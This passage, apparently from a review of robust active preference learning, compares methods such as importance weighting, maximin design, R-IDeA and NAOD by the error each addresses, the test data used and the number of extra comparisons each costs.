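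Only the biased-judge experiment used real preferences. Go and Isaac included a simulated preference task, where using their score led to a different question than using ordinary information gain. However, they set the radius from the known distance between two priors. Tests of the other methods used regression, A/B tests, physical models or image data.

| Method | Error it addresses | Test data |
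|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Unrepresentative questions | Regression and image classification |
| Go and Isaac | Wrong prior | Simulated preferences, A/B tests and drug doses |
| Maximin design | Wrong prior or noise model | Simulated regression and A/B tests |
| R-IDeA | Wrong model and unrepresentative questions | Simulated curves, sound sources and drug doses |
| NAOD | Judge's offset | Simulations and Chatbot Arena votes |

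Asking some questions at random can help protect against a wrong noise model, and it requires few extra comparisons. In Park and Collins's simulations, random selection needed about 1.7 times as many comparisons as information gain. If progress from the two kinds of question adds up, a learner that chose 20% of its questions at random would need about 9% more comparisons than one using information gain alone.

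Importance weights can remove the error caused by adaptive selection, but they increase sampling variance. Suppose that error is 0.3 in an estimated gap near a tie, and the weights would remove it but make 100 answers only as precise as 36 unweighted ones. The sampling variance after n answers rises from about 4/n to 11/n, so the weights reduce the total squared error only after about 80 answers, and a robot that asks ten questions would do better without them.

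Maximin design slows the learner's updates. An α of 0.52 roughly doubles the number of questions needed for a given level of certainty, even if the noise model is right. Maximin design is a poor choice for a system that needs only a ranking and lets the reward rescale freely, since a wrong β̂ is then harmless. It makes more sense when a confident mistake would have serious consequences.

NAOD needs data before it can select anything. In the Chatbot Arena test, Du and colleagues used 8,575 past comparisons to learn how the judges deviate from people, and did not count these towards the budget. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers and 960 human votes, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when past data were scarce. The two were about equal with roughly 960 past comparisons, and the adjusted design was better with twice as many.
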